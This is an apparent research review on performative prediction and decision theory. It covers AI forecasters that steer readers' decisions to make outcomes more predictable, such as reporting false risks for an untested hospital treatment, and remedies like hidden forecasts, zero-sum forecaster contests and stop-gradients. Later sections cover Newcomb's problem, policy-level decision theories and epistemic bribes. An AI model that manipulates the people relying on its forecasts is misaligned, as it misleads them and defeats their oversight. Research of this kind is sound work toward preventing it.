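Another remedy is to ask the forecaster what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed this for AI oracles in 2017. A designer can hide a random share of the forecasts, score only those, and release the rest unscored. A hidden forecast can't change its outcome, so f is constant for every scored forecast, and any strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal again. Treutlein and Hudson regard forecasts about things the forecaster can't influence as the safest kind.

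The answer is honest, but it describes what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Suppose the bank would have a 30% chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing. Under the formula above, printing 30% lowers the chance to 24.6%, so the printed number is wrong. Sometimes this doesn't matter. For the intensive care unit, the unread forecast is 90%, which is what doctors need to know about patients who don't get extra care, though they can't learn from it whether extra care would help.

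Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. Somebody must go without the information, and when an event happens only once, such as an election, the designer has only one chance to hide the forecast and see the result. A designer who rarely hides forecasts has little data to train on.

### Forecasts for each action the reader might take

Doctors would learn more from a separate forecast for each treatment, such as a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. An omnipredictor gives forecasts of this kind. Both can be accurate whatever the doctors decide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly forecasts temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

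Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, set out when this works. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome. The chance of the outcome given the action then doesn't depend on the forecast, so an accurate conditional forecast always exists. They also prove that no weaker condition guarantees this if all one knows is which variables influence which. In Ortmann's example, economists cause alarm by repeating that a bank will fail once 10% of its customers withdraw. This breaks the first condition because the statement affects depositors by a route other than the action.

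However, conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new way to steer the hospital's decision, because the hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it gives. Suppose a patient's risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, but the forecaster reports 90% and 95%. The hospital withholds the care, so the false forecast is never tested, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.09. An honest forecaster would have led the hospital to give the care and would have had a worse expected squared error, 0.16, because a 20% risk is harder to predict than a 90% one.

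Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that all symmetric scoring rules share this flaw, not just squared error. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so they don't reward survival over death. If a reader always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric rule for a single forecaster can guarantee that the reader ends up with the best action. Boeken and colleagues show that the problem is worse if readers may respond to forecasts in any way. For instance, if a reader picks the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are honest, the forecaster can gain by lying even about the action that the reader takes.

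### Ways around the impossibility

Othman and Sandholm's result depends on the reader always taking the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the forecaster again has an incentive to be honest if the reader gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the score by the chance of the action taken. The score for an action taken 1% of the time is then multiplied by 100, so every action has equal weight in the expected score and the forecaster gains nothing by making one more likely. But the hospital would have to withhold care from some patients at random, including patients it knew the care would save. Hudson doubts that human decision-makers could commit to taking sufficiently bad actions.

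A reader can also give up symmetry and reward the forecaster for good outcomes. If the forecaster earns a point for each survivor, it scores best when the hospital chooses the better treatment. But it can still announce careless numbers, as long as they lead to the right choice, so Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy score. In the hospital example, the better treatment raises the survival rate by 70 percentage points. An accuracy bonus that ranges from 0 to just under 0.7 therefore can't give the forecaster a reason to favor the worse treatment, but it still rewards forecasting the correct survival rate for the treatment given.

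This requires the reader to know how much each outcome is worth and the smallest gap between any two actions. Many goals are not as easy to count as survival. Hudson adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the reader wants or can report, because the forecaster could then manipulate those too.

Since steering lowers the squared error only by making the outcome more predictable, Boeken and colleagues propose to score only the penalty for error. If a forecaster announces p for n similar cases and the outcome occurs in a share h of them, the score is

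(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for the chance variation in h, so the expected value is exactly the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. For the coin, the honest 75% would now beat the exaggerated 83.3%. This method comes closest to producing a forecaster that knows its effect on the outcome and gains nothing from it.

It needs at least two cases with the same forecast and the same true probability, and in practice many more, so it can't be applied to a forecast about a single bank run. It also leaves the forecaster indifferent between some forecasts when a reader might want it to prefer one. If the bank run were repeatable, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have a penalty of zero. The penalty is also zero if the hospital's forecaster lies about extra care, because the lie remains untested, so the forecaster no longer has a reason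 to tell that lie but has no reason to avoid it.

### A contest between forecasters

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. If s is an ordinary strictly proper score and the reader takes action a, forecaster i receives

s(forecast of i for a) − average of s(forecasts of the others for a).

The forecasters' scores add up to zero. When everyone knows the true probabilities, choosing a more predictable action raises everyone's accuracy by the same amount, so no forecaster's score improves. Once the action is fixed, forecaster i can't affect its rivals' scores, so it does best by forecasting honestly.

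The reader still needs a rule for combining forecasts that disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the reader judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. Suppose both forecasters falsely say that extra care leaves a 95% risk of death, so the hospital withholds it. If either one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital provides the care, and that forecaster's expected squared error is lower than the rival's by (0.95 − 0.20)², or about 0.56.

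The rule also discourages overly favourable forecasts. If both forecasters say that patients without extra care have a 10% risk, the hospital withholds that care. One forecaster can instead announce the true risk of 90% without changing the hospital's decision, because the rival's 10% is still the most favourable forecast. The forecaster who told the truth then wins by 0.64. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, and that the reader takes the best action in every equilibrium. With two forecasters, averaging their reports also works if the reader's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition.

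A second theorem shows that zero-sum scores of this kind are the only symmetric rules that can give such a guarantee. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to appear by accident and that designers have to build them in.

The reader also has to describe the actions in enough detail. A diner who asks only about restaurants can still be swayed over what to order. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this. Even if the list is long, the diner can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half would lead to the better meal, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

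Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated reader tended to choose actions with better forecasts, and training let the models learn from their effect on that choice. Without the contest, the models became very accurate about the actions the reader chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the reader's results stopped improving. With the contest, accuracy improved on both measures and the reader's results kept getting better. This is good evidence that the contest removes an incentive to steer the reader's choice, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have that incentive, because Hudson built it into the training.

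Another experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient on the reader's choice, as expected, because the two methods change the model in nearly the same way. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed more of the steering than the stop-gradient did, and removed it faster. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate version benefits when the disputed action is taken.

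The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose one of the hospital's two forecasters knows nothing and always says 50%, and the hospital averages their reports. The ignorant forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so the other forecaster again scores better when patients' outcomes are more predictable. It scores 0.09 by reporting honestly and 0.16 by claiming that the risk with extra care is 95%, which makes the hospital withhold the care. More generally, each forecaster gains by steering the reader towards actions it understands better than its rivals do. A forecaster that can also act can win by predicting something unlikely and then making it happen.

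Using two copies of one model ensures that both have the same knowledge. But the contest then works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed while choosing its own. If a copy expected the other to make the same change, it would expect a score of zero whatever it forecast, and would have no incentive to be accurate.

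## What causal, evidential and policy-level decision theories hold fixed

A forecaster that competes with its own copy has to decide whether the copy's forecast would stay the same if the forecaster changed its own. Decision theorists have argued over a similar question since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb.

A player may take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Earlier, a predictor with a good record guessed which the player would do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that the player would take only that box, and left the box empty if it guessed that the player would take both. Because the predictor has already acted, the player's choice cannot change what is inside.

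Let V(predicted, actual) be the player's winnings when the predictor expected the first policy and the player follows the second.

| | Player takes one box | Player takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor expected both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more to a player who holds the prediction fixed, whichever prediction was made. A player who expects the prediction to match the choice compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, so taking one box is worth $999,000 more.

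Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each action by what it would cause. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each action by how good the result is likely to be, given that the agent takes it, whether or not the action causes that result. If P(s) is the player's probability for prediction s, and P(s | a) is that probability given action a, the two values of an action are

causal value of a = Σ P(s) V(s, a)

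evidential value of a = Σ P(s | a) V(s, a),

where the sums run over the possible predictions. In an example from Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the predictor is right 90% of the time. The evidential value is then $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. A causal theorist who gives the million a probability of q compares 1,000,000q with 1,000,000q + 1,000, and takes both boxes whatever q is. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) puts the disagreement in the same terms: two-boxers hold the past prediction fixed, while one-boxers let it vary with the choice.

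Evidential theorists take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, as Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, so the predictor doesn't have to be nearly infallible. Neal, who defends taking both boxes, thinks a rich experimenter could achieve this accuracy in practice by sorting players into categories, such as field of study, and predicting from past choices in each category. The players must not know how their own category tends to choose. A philosophy student who knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes can work out that the opaque box is empty, and then even an evidential theorist takes both.

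### Where the parallel with performative prediction holds

The decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), separates a policy's two roles in the same way. Taking both boxes corresponds to a performatively stable policy, because a player can't gain by taking only one box if the predictor expects them to take both. Taking one box corresponds to a performatively optimal policy, because it gives the best result when θ = θ′.

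Oesterheld and colleagues draw part of this parallel for forecasts. In their game, one player announces a forecast p and the other tries to match the true probabilities f(p). A forecast is performatively stable exactly when it belongs to a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. A causal decision theorist who believed that the forecast had no causal influence on f(p) could settle only on a stable forecast, while an evidential decision theorist would choose the performatively optimal one. Extending the parallel to Newcomb's boxes and to policies in general is an interpretation, not one of their results.

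Causal decision theory doesn't require a lender or a shop to retrain. Performative effects are causal, and a causal decision theorist counts every effect that follows from a choice. A shopkeeper who follows the theory knows that a higher price drives customers away, and so charges 15, the performatively optimal price. If the biased coin responds to the announcement, a causal theorist who wants the lowest loss announces 83.3%, as an evidential theorist does.

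The theories disagree only about how to treat predictions that others have already made. Suppose customers guess which model a bank will adopt next month and open extra credit lines in advance. When the bank chooses, a causal theorist takes those credit lines as fixed. An evidential theorist who thinks the customers guess well treats the choice of each model as evidence about what they have already done. Both count the choice's effects on what customers do afterwards, including how they guess next time.

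### The argument from rich one-boxers

People who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. One-boxers think this shows that taking one box is the right choice. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the two-boxers' reply that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but flying business class didn't make them rich. On this view, the one-boxers who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

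The chapter also describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the player to get as much as possible. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the player knows the advice without asking.

Evidential theorists would even pay to avoid learning what is in the opaque box. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and will reveal the contents unless the player pays $100,000. A player who saw the contents would take both boxes, which has an evidential value of about $51,000. Paying and then taking one box has an evidential value of $850,000. Two-boxers think it is absurd to pay $100,000 to avoid learning something that is already fixed.

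Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a common test for such disputes: impose each theory on a whole population and compare the average winnings. Making everyone a causal theorist instead of an evidential one gains each person the small sum, x, but raises the chance that the predictor expects both boxes by some amount Δ, which costs an average of Δ times the large sum, z. Causal theory therefore wins only if

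Δ < x/z.

With the standard payoffs, x/z is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor uses only age and education, imposing a theory changes no predictions, and causal theory yields $1,000 more. If the predictor can detect how people reason, evidential theory probably yields more.

A two-boxer can accept this calculation. Imposing a theory before the predictor acts causes the predictions to change, so a causal theorist in a position to do so would also impose one-boxing if Δ were large enough. Players who already face the boxes can't change the predictions. The test compares the effects of rules, so it is a good guide to which rule to teach people, but two-boxers are defending the act of taking both boxes once the prediction has been made.

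Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, tried to remove the conflict instead. The predictor must have relied on something that also leads to the player's choice. If it works through the player's beliefs and desires, a player who examines these already knows everything the choice would reveal. The choice is then no further evidence about what is in the box, so an evidential theorist takes both boxes.

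Brian Skyrms found a gap in this argument, which Huttegger explains with a model of a player deliberating. While undecided, the player still regards taking one box as evidence for the million and leans towards it. As the player becomes more certain, the choice makes less difference to the probability of the million. With the standard payoffs, the options become equally good when that difference falls to a tenth of a percentage point, and deliberation stops there. Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and gets a process that does lead to taking both boxes, but accepts that the theories can still conflict when players expect not to be fully effective as agents.

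### Choices that undermine themselves

Jeffrey also proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent takes for granted that it will make it. In the notation used for the boxes, a policy a is ratifiable if

V(a, a) ≥ V(a, b) for every alternative b.

This is the definition of a stable policy, with winnings in place of losses. In Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes passes the test.

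Sometimes no simple choice still looks best once the agent expects to make it. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people well, has already decided where to wait. If the man expects to stay, he should believe that Death will be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better, but once he expects to flee, Damascus looks better. Retraining had the same problem when the outcome was always the opposite of the forecast.

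He can escape the cycle by tossing a coin, if Death can predict the coin's probabilities but not how it lands. Both cities are then equally dangerous, so he has no reason to change his mind, and he survives half the time. In this problem, the ratifiable policy is also the best one.

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015), Hare and Hedden examine theories on which what an agent ought to do can depend on what it believes it will do. A decision between two options is self-frustrating if choosing either one shows that the other would have been better, as in Death in Damascus, and self-reinforcing if choosing either one shows that it was the better option. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who follows the same policy. Both get 2 if they choose a, both get 1 if they choose b, and both get 0 if their choices differ. An agent that expects to choose b has no reason to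 switch, because the opponent will probably choose b too. Always choosing b is therefore ratifiable, even though always choosing a would earn twice as much.

Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, explains why many philosophers dislike advice that changes in this way. Suppose a player can choose among three doors. Door X loses $100 and door P pays $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor expected X, and nothing otherwise. A causal theorist who currently expects to choose X should choose Q. But once the player decides on Q, they learn that the predictor expected Q and left nothing there, so the theory no longer permits Q and P becomes the only rational choice.

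One reply is that the player hasn't finished thinking. Skyrms, James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius developed versions of causal decision theory in which agents take account of what their inclinations reveal, and look for probabilities at which every action they might take is equally good. In Damascus, this leads to even odds. At the three doors, it leads to P, because a player who realises that X is a bad choice no longer expects the predictor to have put money behind Q.

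Another reply is that theories with steadier advice have problems of their own. Gallow shows that, under some weak assumptions, every theory whose advice never depends on how likely agents think they are to choose each action violates the Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two options are equally good when some event doesn't happen, and the choice has no influence on the event, agents can choose by supposing that it does happen. For instance, a person deciding whether to bet that the world will end tonight can ignore the case in which it does, since nobody will collect. This result doesn't vindicate causal theory, but it shows that its critics have to give up something plausible too.

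*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that Huttegger's method of reconciling evidential and causal decision theory through deliberation works for Newcomb's problem but needs further, questionable assumptions for Death in Damascus.

### Learners that give values to actions

Some learning programs act like two-boxers although nobody gave them a decision theory. A value-based learner, such as Q-learning, favours whichever action has the highest estimated reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions.

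In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box, and predicts one box with that probability. The opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expects one box and nothing otherwise, while the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it does so more often. As p falls toward 0, the learner's average reward over both actions, 5 + 5p, falls toward 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

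Bell and colleagues prove that this is general. Their theorem has two conditions:

- The learner's probability of taking an action whose estimate is at or near the top approaches 1.
- If its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps encountering. If it weren't, some action would earn more than one the learner was still taking. Accurate estimates would eventually show this, and the learner would change its policy.

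A ratifiable policy provably exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its current favourite and occasionally explores at random never adopts this policy, so its own policy never settles.

A softmax learner changes more gradually, because it gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which avoiding Death earns 10 and meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. Going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time is both ratifiable and optimal. Over at least 20,000 runs for each setting, the learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. The researchers also constructed a three-action problem in which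 such learners almost surely never settle. Simulated learners also kept changing in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for a loss is ten times the reward for a win, but the researchers couldn't prove that this always happens.

Self-driving cars are a more practical example. Suppose a company randomly makes its cars drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the cars the same on both, and careful driving probably looks better. If the company then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

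A two-boxer can consistently reject the company's conclusion. Other drivers respond to the policy after the company adopts it, so a causal theorist choosing a policy for the whole fleet would include their response. The experiment went wrong because it compared single actions under one reputation, when the company was choosing a reputation. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxers think the learner is right, since taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the predictor has done.

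Bell and colleagues mention programs that estimate the reward for a whole policy instead of for each action. Such a program avoids these failures in principle, but they leave open how practical it would be.

### Choosing a whole policy

Some decision theorists apply this idea to agents in general. Under policy-level choice, an agent picks the rule of behaviour with the best results, counting the effects of others responding to the rule or predicting it, and then follows the rule whatever it later observes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare several versions by drawing the decision rule and the action as separate variables. Ordinary causal theorists imagine changing only the action, which leaves any prediction of it unchanged, while policy-level causal theorists imagine changing the rule, which may change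 both the action and the prediction.

The difference is clearest when both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it predicts that the player would then leave the $1,000 in the first. Ordinary causal and evidential theorists both take all the money they see, because they already know what the boxes contain. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they can expect $11,000, while a player committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is there can expect $990,010. Both kinds of theorist would therefore pay to bind themselves beforehand.

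Policy-level theorists act as if they had already done so. The theories disagree again in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two agents run identical source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Theory | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
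| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Policy-level causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Policy-level evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Functional decision theory, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a different notion of causation. Its followers imagine changing their source code's output everywhere it runs, so they expect the twin's choice to change too. Policy-level causal theorists imagine changing only their own copy, so they defect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody knows, even in principle, how to discover the "logical" effects that functional decision theory relies on by observation or experiment. They suggest that policy-level evidential theory, which needs only ordinary probabilities, is probably an adequate substitute.

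Two-boxers reply that a commitment is useful only to someone who makes it in time. A causal theorist would make one before the predictor acts, and economists study many such commitments. But a player who sees the million and never made a commitment can take $1,001,000. Leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't change the earlier prediction.

Policy-level theorists answer that players who reason this way rarely get the million. That is true if the predictor can detect their reasoning. If the predictor looks only at where people were born, changing the decision rule does not change the prediction, so even a policy-level causal theorist takes both boxes.

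### A player who might be the prediction

Another way to reach one-boxing leaves causal theory alone and changes what the player believes about where they are. If the predictor works by simulating the player, the simulated player also faces two boxes and can't tell that the situation isn't real. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) develop this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

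Suppose the player thinks there is an even chance of being the simulation. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. In reality, it forgoes $1,000. The expected advantage of one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A causal theorist who cares about the real player's winnings therefore takes one box. Any probability of being the simulation above 1 in 1,001 would be enough.

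The method can also handle less reliable predictors. If the predictor simulates the player half the time and fills the box at random otherwise, its predictions are 75% accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases, so the player's chance of being the simulation is a quarter or a third depending on the approach, but either is large enough to justify taking only one box.

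Cooper and colleagues extend this to problems in which others' behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth, they can assign beliefs under which causal decision theory permits the best policy, though it may also permit worse ones. If the dependence has sudden jumps, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind make the best policy permissible.

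Neal accepts the argument when the predictor simulates people, and thinks nearly perfect predictions would be impossible without simulation. But a predictor who sorts players by their field of study simulates no one, so Neal still takes both boxes in that case. Cooper and colleagues suggest that players should perhaps identify with any prediction that matches their behaviour, even if no simulation took place. A two-boxer can reasonably reject this, because an entry in a table of past choices has no experiences that a player could mistake for their own.

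### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and others, is a theory for agents that can't describe their environment completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a probability and maximises the average result. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected result across those possibilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

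In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two options, and in risky worlds the better-looking option occasionally lost 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6 points. A Bayesian agent that wrongly thought only 1% were risky fell short by about 610, while one with the right probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it 39.6 points short, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent.

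The researchers also gave the agent Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the opaque box if the predictor expected one box and $1 in the transparent one. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, its expected winnings are

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

These rise with p whenever α is above 0.55. As expected, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

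The agent took one box because the researchers let the prediction vary with each policy it considered, a step that two-boxers dispute. Aryal and colleagues present this as a success for infra-Bayesian decision theory, but worst-case planning played no part, because the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. A causal theorist choosing a policy for the predictor to read would also have taken one box. The simulated agent draws its action from that policy and cannot reconsider once the box is full.

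## Beliefs that change their own accuracy

The player in Newcomb's problem wants money, but philosophers have also applied decision theory to a thinker who wants only accurate beliefs. They disagree about what that thinker should hold fixed, much as they do about Newcomb's player. The thinker can affect the facts without publishing a forecast, because confidence alone can change how well someone jumps or whether their boss promotes them.

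A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Philosophers often measure the inaccuracy of a set of credences with the Brier score, which is their average squared error. Epistemic decision theory treats a set of credences as an option whose value is its accuracy. Its supporters want to explain why rational people follow certain rules, such as making the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1.

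In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) describe a forecaster who has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. One of these will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so their average squared error will be 0.26. Two credences of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25 whether or not it rains, so the forecaster should switch to those. This argument assumes that the weather doesn't depend on what the forecaster believes.

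### Alice, Bob and Emily

Hilary Greaves dropped that assumption in 2013 and described several cases in which beliefs affect the facts. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work through three of them:

- **Promotion.** Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence, and she can't hide how confident she is.
- **Leap.** Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and the more confident he is, the more likely he is to succeed.
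- **Imps.** Emily can see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse read her mind, and each is more likely to come out if she doubts that the first child is there.

In the table, x is Alice's credence that she will get the promotion, Bob's that he will make the jump, or Emily's that there is a child on the grass. The errors are totals, and Emily's is for the case where her other ten credences match the chances.

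| Case | Chance that results | Credence that matches the facts | Expected squared error | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1 − 3x + 3x² | 1/2 |
| Leap | x | Any | x(1 − x) | 0 and 1 |
| Imps | 1 − x/2 for each of the ten | 1 | 1 + 3x − 1.5x² | 0 |

Alice has no conflict, because the only credence that matches the chance it produces also has the lowest expected error. Bob's credence always matches his chance of success, but his expected error is still lowest at 0 and 1, where the outcome is certain, as in the extreme version of Merton's bank.

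If Emily believes what she sees, she makes no error about the first child, but each of the other ten has a 50% chance of coming out and adds an error of 0.25, for a total of 2.5. If she denies that the first child is there, she incurs an error of 1, but the other ten are then certain to come out and she can predict this without error. Her expected error rises steadily from x = 0 to x = 1, so believing what she sees gives her the worst expected score. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

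Epistemic decision theory has causal and evidential versions. If q is a set of credences, w is a way the facts could be and I(q, w) is the inaccuracy of q when the facts are w, the two versions minimise

causal: Σ P(w, if the thinker were to adopt q) I(q, w)

evidential: Σ P(w | the thinker adopts q) I(q, w).

They agree about all three cases because the beliefs cause the outcomes. Both recommend 1/2 for Alice, 0 or 1 for Bob, and 0 for Emily.

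The causal and evidential versions disagree when the facts depend on an earlier prediction of what the agent would believe. In another of Greaves's cases, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague is good at predicting beliefs, and if he expected Charlie to think him guilty, he has probably scrambled some files so that each statement in them is as likely to be false as true. On the causal version, Charlie should stay certain of the colleague's guilt, because no belief can now unscramble the files. On the evidential version, if the files contain more than four statements, Charlie should deny the guilt, because denying it would be a sign that the files are reliable.

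### Counting every belief the bribe affects

Joyce and Weatherson think the usual calculation for Emily leaves out most of her beliefs. Someone with views about eleven children also has views about combinations of them, such as whether the first and second are both outside. Joyce and Weatherson argue that a score should count these too. In their example, one forecaster expects a storm, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Another expects no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday, and day-by-day scoring gives the second forecaster the lower total error, 1 against 1.125, even though only the first expected a storm.

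There are 2,048 possible combinations of which children are outside. An honest Emily spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 in which the first child is there, and her total squared error over all the combinations is just under 1. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a false combination and has zero credence in the true one, so her error is 2, about double. Joyce and Weatherson prove that the same happens under many other scoring rules.

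This rules out bribes that require certainty in a completely specified falsehood, but not bribes that require a smaller departure from the evidence. In their example, a thinker can make one uncertain fact certain by raising a well-founded credence in another from 0.9 to 0.91, and accuracy improves even on the fuller count. The reply also doesn't resolve Leap, where Bob doesn't have to give up an accurate belief to gain another.

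### Making beliefs fit the world

Konek and Levinstein accept that Emily's denial could produce more accuracy but still think it would be irrational. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man has picked up margarine, he should change what is in the basket. If the detective has written butter by mistake, he should change the record. Konek and Levinstein think beliefs are like the detective's record, in that they are good if they fit the world and get no credit for making the world fit them.

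They therefore judge adopting a belief separately from having it. The act is good if it has good effects, but the state is irrational if the thinker, given the evidence, ought to prefer another state. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and all eleven children are outside. Being certain that all eleven are there would be more accurate than what she believes, so her state is irrational, even though the ten would go back to tossing coins if she changed her mind.

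In effect, this is the test for a performatively stable policy. Emily passes only if she believes her eyes, Alice passes only if her credence is 1/2, and Bob passes with any credence. Konek and Levinstein thus support taking the world as given when comparing beliefs. Thinkers should still use what they know about how their beliefs affect the facts to work out what the facts are, but they have no duty to exploit that influence. The test also doesn't provide a way to reach a good state. If Alice's credence is 0.2, her chance of promotion is 0.8, so she would prefer a credence of 0.8. If she adopted it, her chance would fall to 0.2 and she would prefer her old credence again.

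Konek and Levinstein's account needs an extra rule, because once Emily takes the bribe, she is certain there is no child on the grass and would expect her own beliefs to be perfectly accurate. They say she should estimate accuracy from the objective chances she knows about, even where her own credences differ. They admit this doesn't cover every case, since someone could also bribe her to be wrong about the chances.

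Sometimes no belief passes the test for rationality. Suppose Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 1/2, and certainly won't otherwise. Konek and Levinstein accept that she is then irrational whatever she believes, and they blame the situation.

In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen objects that their conclusion doesn't follow from what makes beliefs valuable. A car trader is choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value, and knows that the new one will lose value as soon as someone buys it. The trader values a car by its market value, however it came to have that value, but should obviously consider how buying the car will change its price. If rational belief aims at acquiring accuracy, a thinker should likewise consider how adopting a belief will change its accuracy.

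Konek and Levinstein's best answer is an analogy with presents. Someone could guarantee that a partner will like a gift by buying socks and giving the partner a pill that creates a desire for socks. The gift would match the desire, but in the wrong way. I think this is convincing about presents and probably about beliefs, but it means accuracy is no longer the only aim, because an accuracy score doesn't record how the match came about.

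### Counting only a belief's effect on itself

In *You should believe and desire what would be best*, Roth (2026) thinks that some effects of believing must count toward what you should believe. Suppose the evidence shows that your friend Artie is a murderer, but you can't bring yourself to believe it. You then have excellent evidence for the statement "Artie is the murderer, and I don't believe it." It would be absurd to believe this statement, because believing it would make it false.

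Roth concludes that people should believe what it would be best to believe, but adds that causing other good beliefs does not make a belief better. Emily must therefore turn down the bribe, because it would benefit only her other ten beliefs. Bob may believe either that he will succeed or that he will fail, since either belief would make itself true. This is rather like a path-specific objective, in that a belief gets credit for its effect on its own truth but not for its effects on anything else.

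Roth also uses Artie to argue that views like Konek and Levinstein's would require the absurd belief, because it is true and well supported. Konek and Levinstein's test seems to escape this objection, because anyone who believed the statement would know that they believed it, would see that it was now false, and ought to prefer a different state.

An ordinary case from Marxen is a harder problem for Roth. Sony has to do some unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. If he becomes very pessimistic, he will skip it and do badly, and judging by his history, he has a 50% chance of avoiding this. A credence of 1/2 that he will do badly seems right, but its expected squared error is 0.25. If he becomes certain that he will do badly, he almost certainly will, and his expected error is close to zero. This gain comes entirely from the belief's effect on its own truth, so Roth's restriction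 doesn't obviously block it.

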